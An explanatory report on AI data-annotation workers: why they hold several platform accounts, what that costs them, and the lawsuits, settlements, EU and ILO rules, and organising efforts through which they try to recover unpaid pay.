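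Another job can also provide benefits that platforms don't. In the ILO survey, 44% of people with a larger income elsewhere had a pension or retirement plan and 66% had health insurance, compared with 16% and 52% of those who relied mainly on online tasks. The cover mostly came from a main job or a family member. A teacher who annotates in the evenings can accept a rate that leaves nothing for sick days or retirement, because the school already pays for them. Someone with no other job has to compete with the teacher at the same rate.

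It is harder to test whether annotators hold several jobs as insurance against late pay or a closed account, because they would want a second income for this reason even if nothing had gone wrong yet. One Mechanical Turk worker said, "I would be afraid to completely do MTurk by itself", which sounds like this motive, but the worker could have been afraid of running out of tasks. It would be better evidence if people who had lost an account were more likely to open others, or if workers deliberately chose platforms with different payment providers, but none of these surveys tested for either.

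Alejandra's other work could have helped when Appen deactivated her account, but it didn't help when she tore a retina in April 2023 and needed laser surgery. She couldn't do any of her work for two months, so she earned nothing. Employees in many countries would have had sick pay.

Workers value flexible hours highly, but this explains why they choose annotation better than it explains why they work on several platforms. In the EnCOre survey, 30% of respondents gave choosing their own hours as their main reason for doing online tasks, ahead of a low or irregular salary (23%). The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of privilege, because many respondents needed work that would fit around long commutes, split shifts or a badly paid job. A bus driver with four free hours between shifts may value flexibility highly and still prefer one better-paid job.

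Wanting variety seems to be a minor reason for holding several jobs. Only 10% of the ILO respondents worked online mainly because they enjoyed it. 41% were looking for other paid work, and of these, 63% cited a lack of decently paid work on the platform and 28% (about 11% of all respondents) wanted to do something different. Respondents could give more than one reason.

Another 34% of those looking for work said that online tasks were a stopgap until they found another job. Combs reports that many of the American annotators surveyed by Oxford Economics also saw the role as a stepping stone. Oxford Economics found that 94% were drawn to it by the income. A person between jobs will appear to hold several jobs for a few weeks if the new job starts before the last annotation project ends.

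On balance, the irregular supply of tasks best explains why people use several platforms, and inadequate pay from their other jobs best explains why employed people take up annotation. But this evidence is mostly about small online tasks in 2017. These explanations may apply less to a lawyer on Mercor, who could be using two platforms to compare rates.

### How much a second platform helps

A second platform is useful only if it has tasks when the first one doesn't. Suppose each of two platforms has no work in 40% of weeks. If these weeks are independent, neither platform has work in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of weeks. A worker using both would go without tasks for about eight weeks a year, compared with about 21 on one platform.

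If both platforms serve the same clients and those clients stop ordering at the same time, both will be empty in 40% of weeks. The second account adds nothing. Most pairs of platforms will fall somewhere between these cases, and the share of weeks in which both are empty is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of weeks in which each platform is empty and r is the correlation between their gaps, from 0 for independent gaps to 1 for identical ones. With p at 40% and r at 0.5, both platforms are empty in 28% of weeks.

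Workers often can't tell how closely two platforms are linked. More people in the Egyptian survey had used UHRS, Microsoft's task system, than any other platform. Workers reach it through other companies, including Clickworker, Appen and OneForma. If someone uses both Clickworker and Appen to reach UHRS, a week with few Microsoft tasks could leave them with no work on either.

Annotators can also benefit when two platforms share a client. If the client moves a project from one platform to the other, the first queue empties as the second fills, and a worker with accounts at both can switch. Sharing a client hurts workers when that client stops buying data altogether. Annotators who don't know the client's name can't plan for either case.

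A second platform gives less protection against risks that both platforms share. If both pay through the same digital wallet and the wallet company freezes the worker's account, the worker can't get the money from either. A salaried job paid into a bank account is safer in this respect, because a freeze at Airtm or a lack of orders from Microsoft doesn't affect it.

### The costs of spreading work

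More than half of the ILO respondents used only one platform, even though most wanted more work. Berg and colleagues attribute this to the effort of joining others, where newcomers have to take unpaid tests, build up a reputation and learn new kinds of task before they can get the better work. The EnCOre researchers make the same point and add that ratings usually can't be transferred, so a worker with 2,000 approved tasks on one site starts with no record on the next.

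To include unpaid time in the example, suppose a worker wants ten paid hours a week at $10 an hour, and any platform with tasks can supply them. Joining a platform takes six unpaid hours, and checking it for tasks takes another hour every week, for a total of 58 hours in the first year. Each platform has no tasks in 40% of weeks, independently of the others.

| Platform added | Extra weeks with work | Extra earnings in the first year | Earnings per extra hour, paid and unpaid |
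|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 12.5 | $1,248 | $6.83 |
| Third | 5.0 | $499 | $4.63 |
| Fourth | 2.0 | $200 | $2.56 |
| Fifth | 0.8 | $80 | $1.21 |

If each platform has no work in 40% of weeks, a second is probably worth joining, but a fifth almost certainly isn't, because it would add less than one week of work a year. Fuentes works on five, which makes more sense if her platforms run out of work much more often than that. If each had no work in 80% of weeks, the fifth would add more than four weeks of work a year. Her choice would also make sense if no single platform offered her a full day's tasks even when it had work.

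Outlier workers told Down that they had to take repeated, unpaid interviews with an AI system to qualify for certain assignments, so even a person with one account may keep doing unpaid work to qualify for tasks after joining. Abdi found that Fiverr's ranking system favours sellers who already have reviews. The site also takes 20% of each sale and holds the money for 14 days, so a worker who moves there from a platform that pays faster can be short of cash for the first two weeks.

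Splitting work across platforms can also leave workers with balances too small to withdraw. If each platform has a $10 withdrawal minimum, a worker who earns $40 on one platform can withdraw all of it, but a worker who earns $8 on each of five can't withdraw anything yet.

Extra platforms and jobs also make the working day longer. In the ILO survey, 36% regularly worked seven days a week and 43% worked between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., some because tasks appeared then and others because they had commitments during the day. Among people with another job, almost 45% did online tasks while at that job. About 10% did them only during those working hours, because their main job bored them. Only 36% thought their employer would accept this, so some were presumably risking a steady wage for a small amount of extra income.

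Among workers in Egypt, Raymond and colleagues found that 51% of women checked for new work more than once a day, compared with 38% of men, although women averaged slightly fewer hours on platforms and earned slightly less. Each extra account would mean more checking.

Workers who have lost a project may also find it hard to turn down the next one. Katya, the writer whose first Mercor project ended within days, was offered another at 6:30 on a Sunday evening. She told 凤凰网 that the sudden end of the first project had left her nervous, so she accepted. The introductory video call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she kept working until she had to sleep.

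## What workers can do to recover pay

How much a worker can recover depends mainly on whether the law treats them as a contractor or an employee. A contractor can claim what the platform promised to pay, while an employee can also claim what the law requires for the hours they worked, whatever the contract says.

### What contractors and employees can claim

In California, employees have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, meal and rest breaks, timely pay and repayment of business expenses, and their employers must keep accurate payroll records. Contractors have none of these protections, according to *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by Clarkson Law Firm, which has sued Scale AI. Contractors can still sue a platform for breaking its contract, but the contract may not require pay for tests or for time when no tasks are available.

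| Unpaid item | Contractor's claim | California employee's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks | The amount the contract promised | Unpaid wages |
| Rejected tasks | Usually nothing, if the contract pays only for accepted work | At least the minimum wage for the time |
| Required training | Usually nothing | Wages for the time |
| Waiting | Usually nothing | Wages, if the employer required them to wait |

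Suppose a platform owes someone $60 for accepted tasks, and they also did four hours of unpaid training. A contractor can claim the $60. An employee can also claim pay for the training, which at a minimum wage of $15 an hour brings the total to at least $120.

American federal law helps employees much less with unpaid time, because it generally compares the minimum wage with average pay over the week. An employee who earns $500 for 20 paid hours in a week and works another ten unpaid averages $16.67 an hour, well above the federal minimum of $7.25. California courts don't allow this averaging, which is one reason workers can recover more in a state lawsuit than in a federal one.

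Contractors may also have to prove what they are owed without payroll records, which is hard when, like Alejandra, the Appen worker in Peru, they can no longer open their earnings reports. Workers are safest saving a record of the task rate, their hours and the promised payment date while their account is still open.

Most contractors start with the platform's own support and appeals, which are free, but the platform is judging a claim against itself.

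### The McKinney case and the ABC test

Steve McKinney's lawsuit, the main California case against Scale AI, also named the staffing firm HireArt and Scale AI's top executives. In the complaint, McKinney called the company's control over workers "Orwellian", according to King & Siegel, a California employment law firm. He alleged that Scale AI took periodic screenshots of workers' computers, cut their pay when tasks ran over its time estimates, and moved them to lower-paying projects without notice. He also alleged that workers had to do unpaid training and project preparation, and that they risked losing their place if they complained.

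His lawyers relied on California's ABC test, which presumes that a worker is an employee. To treat someone as a contractor, the company has to prove all three of these conditions:

1. The worker is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in practice.
2. The work is outside the usual course of the company's business.
3. The worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

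Scale AI's argument that people choose their own hours helps it with the first condition, though timers and screenshots count against it. The second condition is much harder for the company to meet, because it sells labelled data and the workers do the labelling. Failing the second condition is enough to fail the test, even if a platform lets people work whenever they like.

The third condition depends more on the person. A translator with her own clients might meet it, while a teacher who trains chatbots in the evenings probably wouldn't. An annotator with accounts on five platforms isn't necessarily running a business either, because the platforms choose the tasks and set the rates.

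King & Siegel, a law firm that advertises for clients with similar claims, thinks Scale AI would have struggled with the first two conditions. That seems right about the second. Scale AI disputed McKinney's allegations, and they settled before trial, so the case didn't determine whether Scale AI's workers were employees.

### What the settlement is worth to each worker

The $12.5 million settlement covers everyone who worked as a contributor for Scale AI or Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Scale AI denies liability. The San Francisco court has given preliminary approval, which normally allows the lawyers to notify the workers covered. Those workers can then object or leave the settlement before the judge makes a final decision.

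The final number of those people and the payment each will receive do not appear to be public. McKinney's suit sought to represent an estimated 10,000 to 20,000 California workers, according to New England Biz Law Update. He sued more than a year before the settlement period ended, so the number could be higher. The table shows the average payment for three possible group sizes, assuming that everyone gets a share. The last column assumes that a third of the fund goes to lawyers and other costs.

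| People covered | Average before costs | Average after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1,250 | $833 |
| 20,000 | $625 | $417 |
| 40,000 | $313 | $208 |

Few people will get exactly the average. If the fund is divided in proportion to weeks worked, someone who worked for a year would get 52 times as much as someone who worked for a week.

At $25 an hour, the bottom of the range that McKinney said recruiters had promised, $417 would cover less than 17 hours of work. That might repay somebody who lost a few days to training, but not somebody who had waited for tasks every week for two years. New England Biz Law Update put the potential damages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If the damages were $200 million, the settlement would be about 6% of that amount. But the workers would have had to win nearly everything to recover that much, and they could have received nothing at trial.

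The settlement does at least combine claims that are too small for workers to hire lawyers over individually. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer to recover $150, but 10,000 such claims are worth $1.5 million together.

A settlement can also change how a company treats its workers. In a case outside annotation, San Francisco sued a gig staffing company, which settled for $2.3 million and promised to make all its California workers employees, according to Law360's *Staffing App Will Pay $2.3M, Treat Drivers As Employees*. King & Siegel's account of the Scale AI settlement includes no such change. If there was none, an annotator who joins Outlier in California today gets the same contract terms that McKinney challenged.

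People outside California get nothing from the settlement fund, even if they did the same tasks. Clarkson says that people "employed by a company headquartered in California" may have claims under the state's law wherever they live. That argument could help Outlier workers in Ohio or even Kenya, but relying on it would be risky.

Workers who bring their own claims in California generally have three years to sue under its wage laws and up to four to sue for unfair business practices, according to Clarkson. An employee who did unpaid training in January 2023 would have had until January 2026 to bring a wage claim and would still have until January 2027 to bring an unfair business practices claim. The settlement period starts four years before the month in which McKinney sued, probably because of the longer limit.

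### Other American cases

In May 2025 Clarkson filed a second class action in the same court, against Surge AI. It alleges that the company deliberately misclassified its workers and failed to pay the minimum wage, overtime, training time and expenses. If the case reaches a judgment, the court could rule on annotators' status, which Scale AI's settlement left undecided.

Becoming an employee doesn't guarantee full pay. Chloe Agape, who lives in New York, started at Scale AI as a contractor in November 2023. The company made her a full-time hourly employee by March 2024 and put her on a salary that June, though she says her work stayed much the same. She alleges in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco that the company's time-tracking software left out meetings and phone calls, and that she got no meal or rest breaks even as a full-time employee, according to Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with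 another labor lawsuit*. If she is right, becoming an employee strengthened her legal claims, but the company still didn't count her hours properly.

On 9 May 2025, the day Agape filed her suit, the US Department of Labor dropped an investigation into Scale AI, HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Since at least August 2024, it had been looking into possible violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. Gazetteer SF connects the decision to the Trump administration's looser enforcement of rules on contract work. Workers lost an investigator that could have demanded company records in every state, free of charge to them, though dropping the case doesn't show that the companies complied with the law.

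### Whether employee status would reduce flexible work

Scale AI has responded to these lawsuits by saying that it pays fairly and offers flexible work that people want. Its spokesperson, Natalia Montalvo, told Gazetteer SF that feedback from contributors was "overwhelmingly positive". Employers' representatives made a related argument for looser rules in negotiations over a global treaty on platform work. They have a point, because a platform that had to pay people for time spent waiting for tasks would probably limit how many could do so.

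Suppose a platform has 5,000 hours of tasks a week, pays $20 an hour and divides the work equally among 1,000 contractors. Each works five hours, earns $100 and spends another two hours waiting without pay. Paying $15 for each hour of waiting would add $30,000 to the platform's weekly wage bill of $100,000. The platform could avoid most of that cost by keeping 250 people and giving each of them 20 hours. Those 250 would earn $400 a week, and the other 750 would lose their weekly $100.

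Such a rule would help people who depend on annotation, like Clara, who had no other job and needed money for rent. But it could hurt students and people with salaried jobs who treat annotation as extra income and may be happy with five hours, and both groups are large.

Employment law doesn't require fixed shifts, so a platform could let employees book hours a day ahead and accept bookings only when it expected to have tasks. Employees would lose the freedom to log on at any moment, but that freedom is worth little when there are no tasks. Appen already has salaried data workers near Manila, so employment is workable for some projects. It would be hardest to arrange for a rare specialist whom a client needs for three hours a month.

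Nobody appears to have measured how many annotators would lose work if platforms had to employ them. The platforms could estimate it from their own records of who logs on and for how long.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which governments adopted in October 2024, also makes it easier for workers to prove they are employees. Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a personal blog post, explains the directive's main rule. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment, and the platform has to prove that the worker is self-employed.

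In Europe, an annotator would first have to point to signs of control, such as task timers or screen monitoring, to be presumed an employee, whereas California's test presumes employment from the start. Each country decides how to write the rule into its own law, and Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, expect the presumption to be challenging in some countries.

Other parts of the directive should help people who remain self-employed. They get human review of significant decisions, a way to contest those decisions and information about automated systems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). An Outlier worker whose account was closed with money in it could ask for a human review. Platforms also have to declare work in the country where people do it, which should make a company based in San Francisco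 harder for labour inspectors to overlook.

EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Only four of the 27 did so, according to a report the next day (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had already done so just before the deadline (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth seems to be Lithuania, which is listed with the other three in Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*.

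About half of the countries without a law were debating one on 1 December, and France was still drafting its own. Countries that missed the deadline risk fines. According to Stawiska, unions warn that some governments plan to use the new laws to weaken existing worker protections.

For now, an annotator's rights depend on which country they live in. A directive mainly binds governments, so workers in the other 23 countries generally can't use it to sue a private company until their parliaments put it into national law. An annotator in Milan may be able to rely on the presumption this month, while someone doing the same Outlier project in Paris has to use existing French law.

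Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the European Parliament who helped pass the directive, told Rojas that it doesn't mention click workers (people who do small online tasks). This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the directive covers both online and in-person platform work. But governments that think only of delivery riders may write national rules that fit annotators badly. For example, a rule that listed only uniforms and delivery routes as signs of control would not cover a twenty-minute task timer.

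### The privacy complaints about Outlier

noyb's five complaints of October 2026 are about personal data, but they bear on pay in two ways. noyb wants regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria to examine how Outlier assigns tasks, besides fining Scale AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance of Outlier* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. An inquiry could explain why one worker gets a full queue while another, with the same qualifications, gets nothing.

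The tracking data could also serve as evidence of unpaid time. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers monitor people as they work. DiPLab found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. If so, a worker whom Outlier paid for only 20 minutes of a 30-minute task could use the file to show how long the task took, provided the company handed it over.

Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, Popular AI reports. Even if the regulators side with noyb, any fine would go to the state, so workers would still need to bring their own pay claims, though perhaps with much better records.

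### The ILO's new convention

In June 2026 the International Labour Conference, where the ILO's member countries meet each year to set labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, Britain abstained, and Indonesia, where Outlier recruits, voted in favour.

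The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online work such as data labelling, and most of it applies to the self-employed. It requires governments to make sure that platforms pay workers what they owe "in a timely manner, in full". Platforms must also give workers accurate information about their pay and any deductions. When an automated system withholds money or closes an account, the worker can ask for a review, which must involve a human.

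The convention's protection for pay is limited because it defines payment as the amount due under the law, a collective agreement or the contract. If a contract pays only for accepted tasks, a platform may owe nothing for rejected ones and can comply without paying for them. The right to a review also covers only an "amount due", so it would help most with software faults and frozen balances, where the platform has already accepted the work.

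Under the treaty, employees must get at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider whether to set a minimum for other workers. The treaty also includes no presumption that workers are employees. OnLabor, a labour law blog, expects the arguments over minimum pay and employment status to move to national parliaments.

Under the convention, the law of the country where the work is done should "preferably" govern the contract. A Peruvian annotator might therefore be able to make a claim under Peruvian law instead of American law. But this isn't guaranteed, because the convention also directs governments to take contracts into account and allows for exceptions in national law.

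None of this is binding yet. The treaty takes effect twelve months after two countries have ratified it, and only in countries that have ratified. No country appears to have done so by early December 2026, so the treaty can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. BWI's *Mauritius*, a news item from an international union federation, reports that in September Mauritian unions pressed their labour minister to ratify. Delegates ran out of time to finish a companion document with detailed advice on applying the treaty.

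A poor country that ratifies the treaty alone risks losing work, because a platform can move its projects elsewhere, as Remotasks did when it left Kenya. The risk falls if many countries with large annotation workforces ratify together. This is the best argument for choosing a global treaty, even one with this many gaps, over separate national laws.

### What Remotasks and Appen changed after Fairwork's reviews

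Platforms can change their rules without a court ruling or a new law. Fairwork counted 56 changes by the platforms it reviewed between July 2023 and its 2025 report, compared with 17 in the previous round. The main changes affecting pay at Remotasks and Appen are below.

| Platform | Change | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Remotasks | Pays for loading and reviewing a task before annotation | Unpaid preparation |
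| Remotasks | Caps the tasks one person can claim and monitors how many workers are active | Too many people for the available tasks |
| Remotasks | Offers support to people who have lost their accounts | Unexplained deactivation |
| Appen | Revised its policy on tests before jobs and cut the number of unpaid assessments | Unpaid tests |

Paying for loading time can noticeably raise a worker's earnings. Suppose a task pays $6 an hour and takes two minutes to load and read and eight minutes to annotate. A worker paid only for the annotation earns $4.80 per hour worked, while one paid for all ten minutes earns $6. The worker would gain nothing, however, if the platform started paying for loading but cut the hourly rate to $4.80.

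Appen's change is harder to value without knowing how many unpaid tests remain. The cap on tasks shifts some work from faster workers to slower ones but doesn't create any more.

Fairwork estimates that the 56 changes will affect around two million workers. This includes workers on all the platforms that made changes, not just these two, and a change may affect workers without raising their pay. The changes have the advantage of applying in every country where the platform operates, but they don't return money that workers have already lost, and a company can drop them as easily as it adopted them.

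### Options for workers outside the US and the EU

Kenya has no law on data annotation, so workers there have tried to get better terms by organising. The Data Labelers Association, an 800-member group in Nairobi, planned to publish a code of conduct for the large platforms in October 2025. In it, the association would ask for employment contracts with "equitable pay", the right to take breaks, freedom to organise, and psychological support for people who handle harmful content.

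The association doesn't appear to have won back pay or an agreement from any platform. Rojas reported that the association was considering legal action against Remotasks over the accounts that closed in March 2024. A joint claim makes sense for the same reason as in California. If all 800 members were owed $45, the balance that one Kenyan user said he had lost, their joint claim would total $36,000. They would still need a court that could make a company with no operations in Kenya pay.

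Workers who organise risk losing their jobs. In September 2025 the Google supplier GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay differences and asked for better conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, had joined a union campaign for sick leave and paid time off. He thought the company wanted "docile annotators". GlobalLogic declined to comment, and the timing alone doesn't prove why it dismissed them. Google said that GlobalLogic, as the employer, was responsible for working conditions. Contractors on a platform have even less protection, because the company can stop sending them tasks.

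Clients could do more than most governments, since they can set conditions for their suppliers in any country. Anthropic told Rojas that it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labellers, more than twice the top rate Outlier advertises to Telugu speakers in India. It is unclear whether this rule applies worldwide or counts unpaid time. Someone on $16 an hour who is paid for only three-quarters of their hours makes $12 an hour. OpenAI says it also has rules on fair pay for its subcontractors. But annotators can't easily complain to a client about a breach if the platform hides the client behind a code name.

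Chaibi thinks a separate EU directive could help annotators elsewhere, because it requires companies to watch for human rights abuses throughout their supply chains. It could make a European company that buys labelled data responsible for unpaid work in Nairobi. But member states have been questioning that law too.
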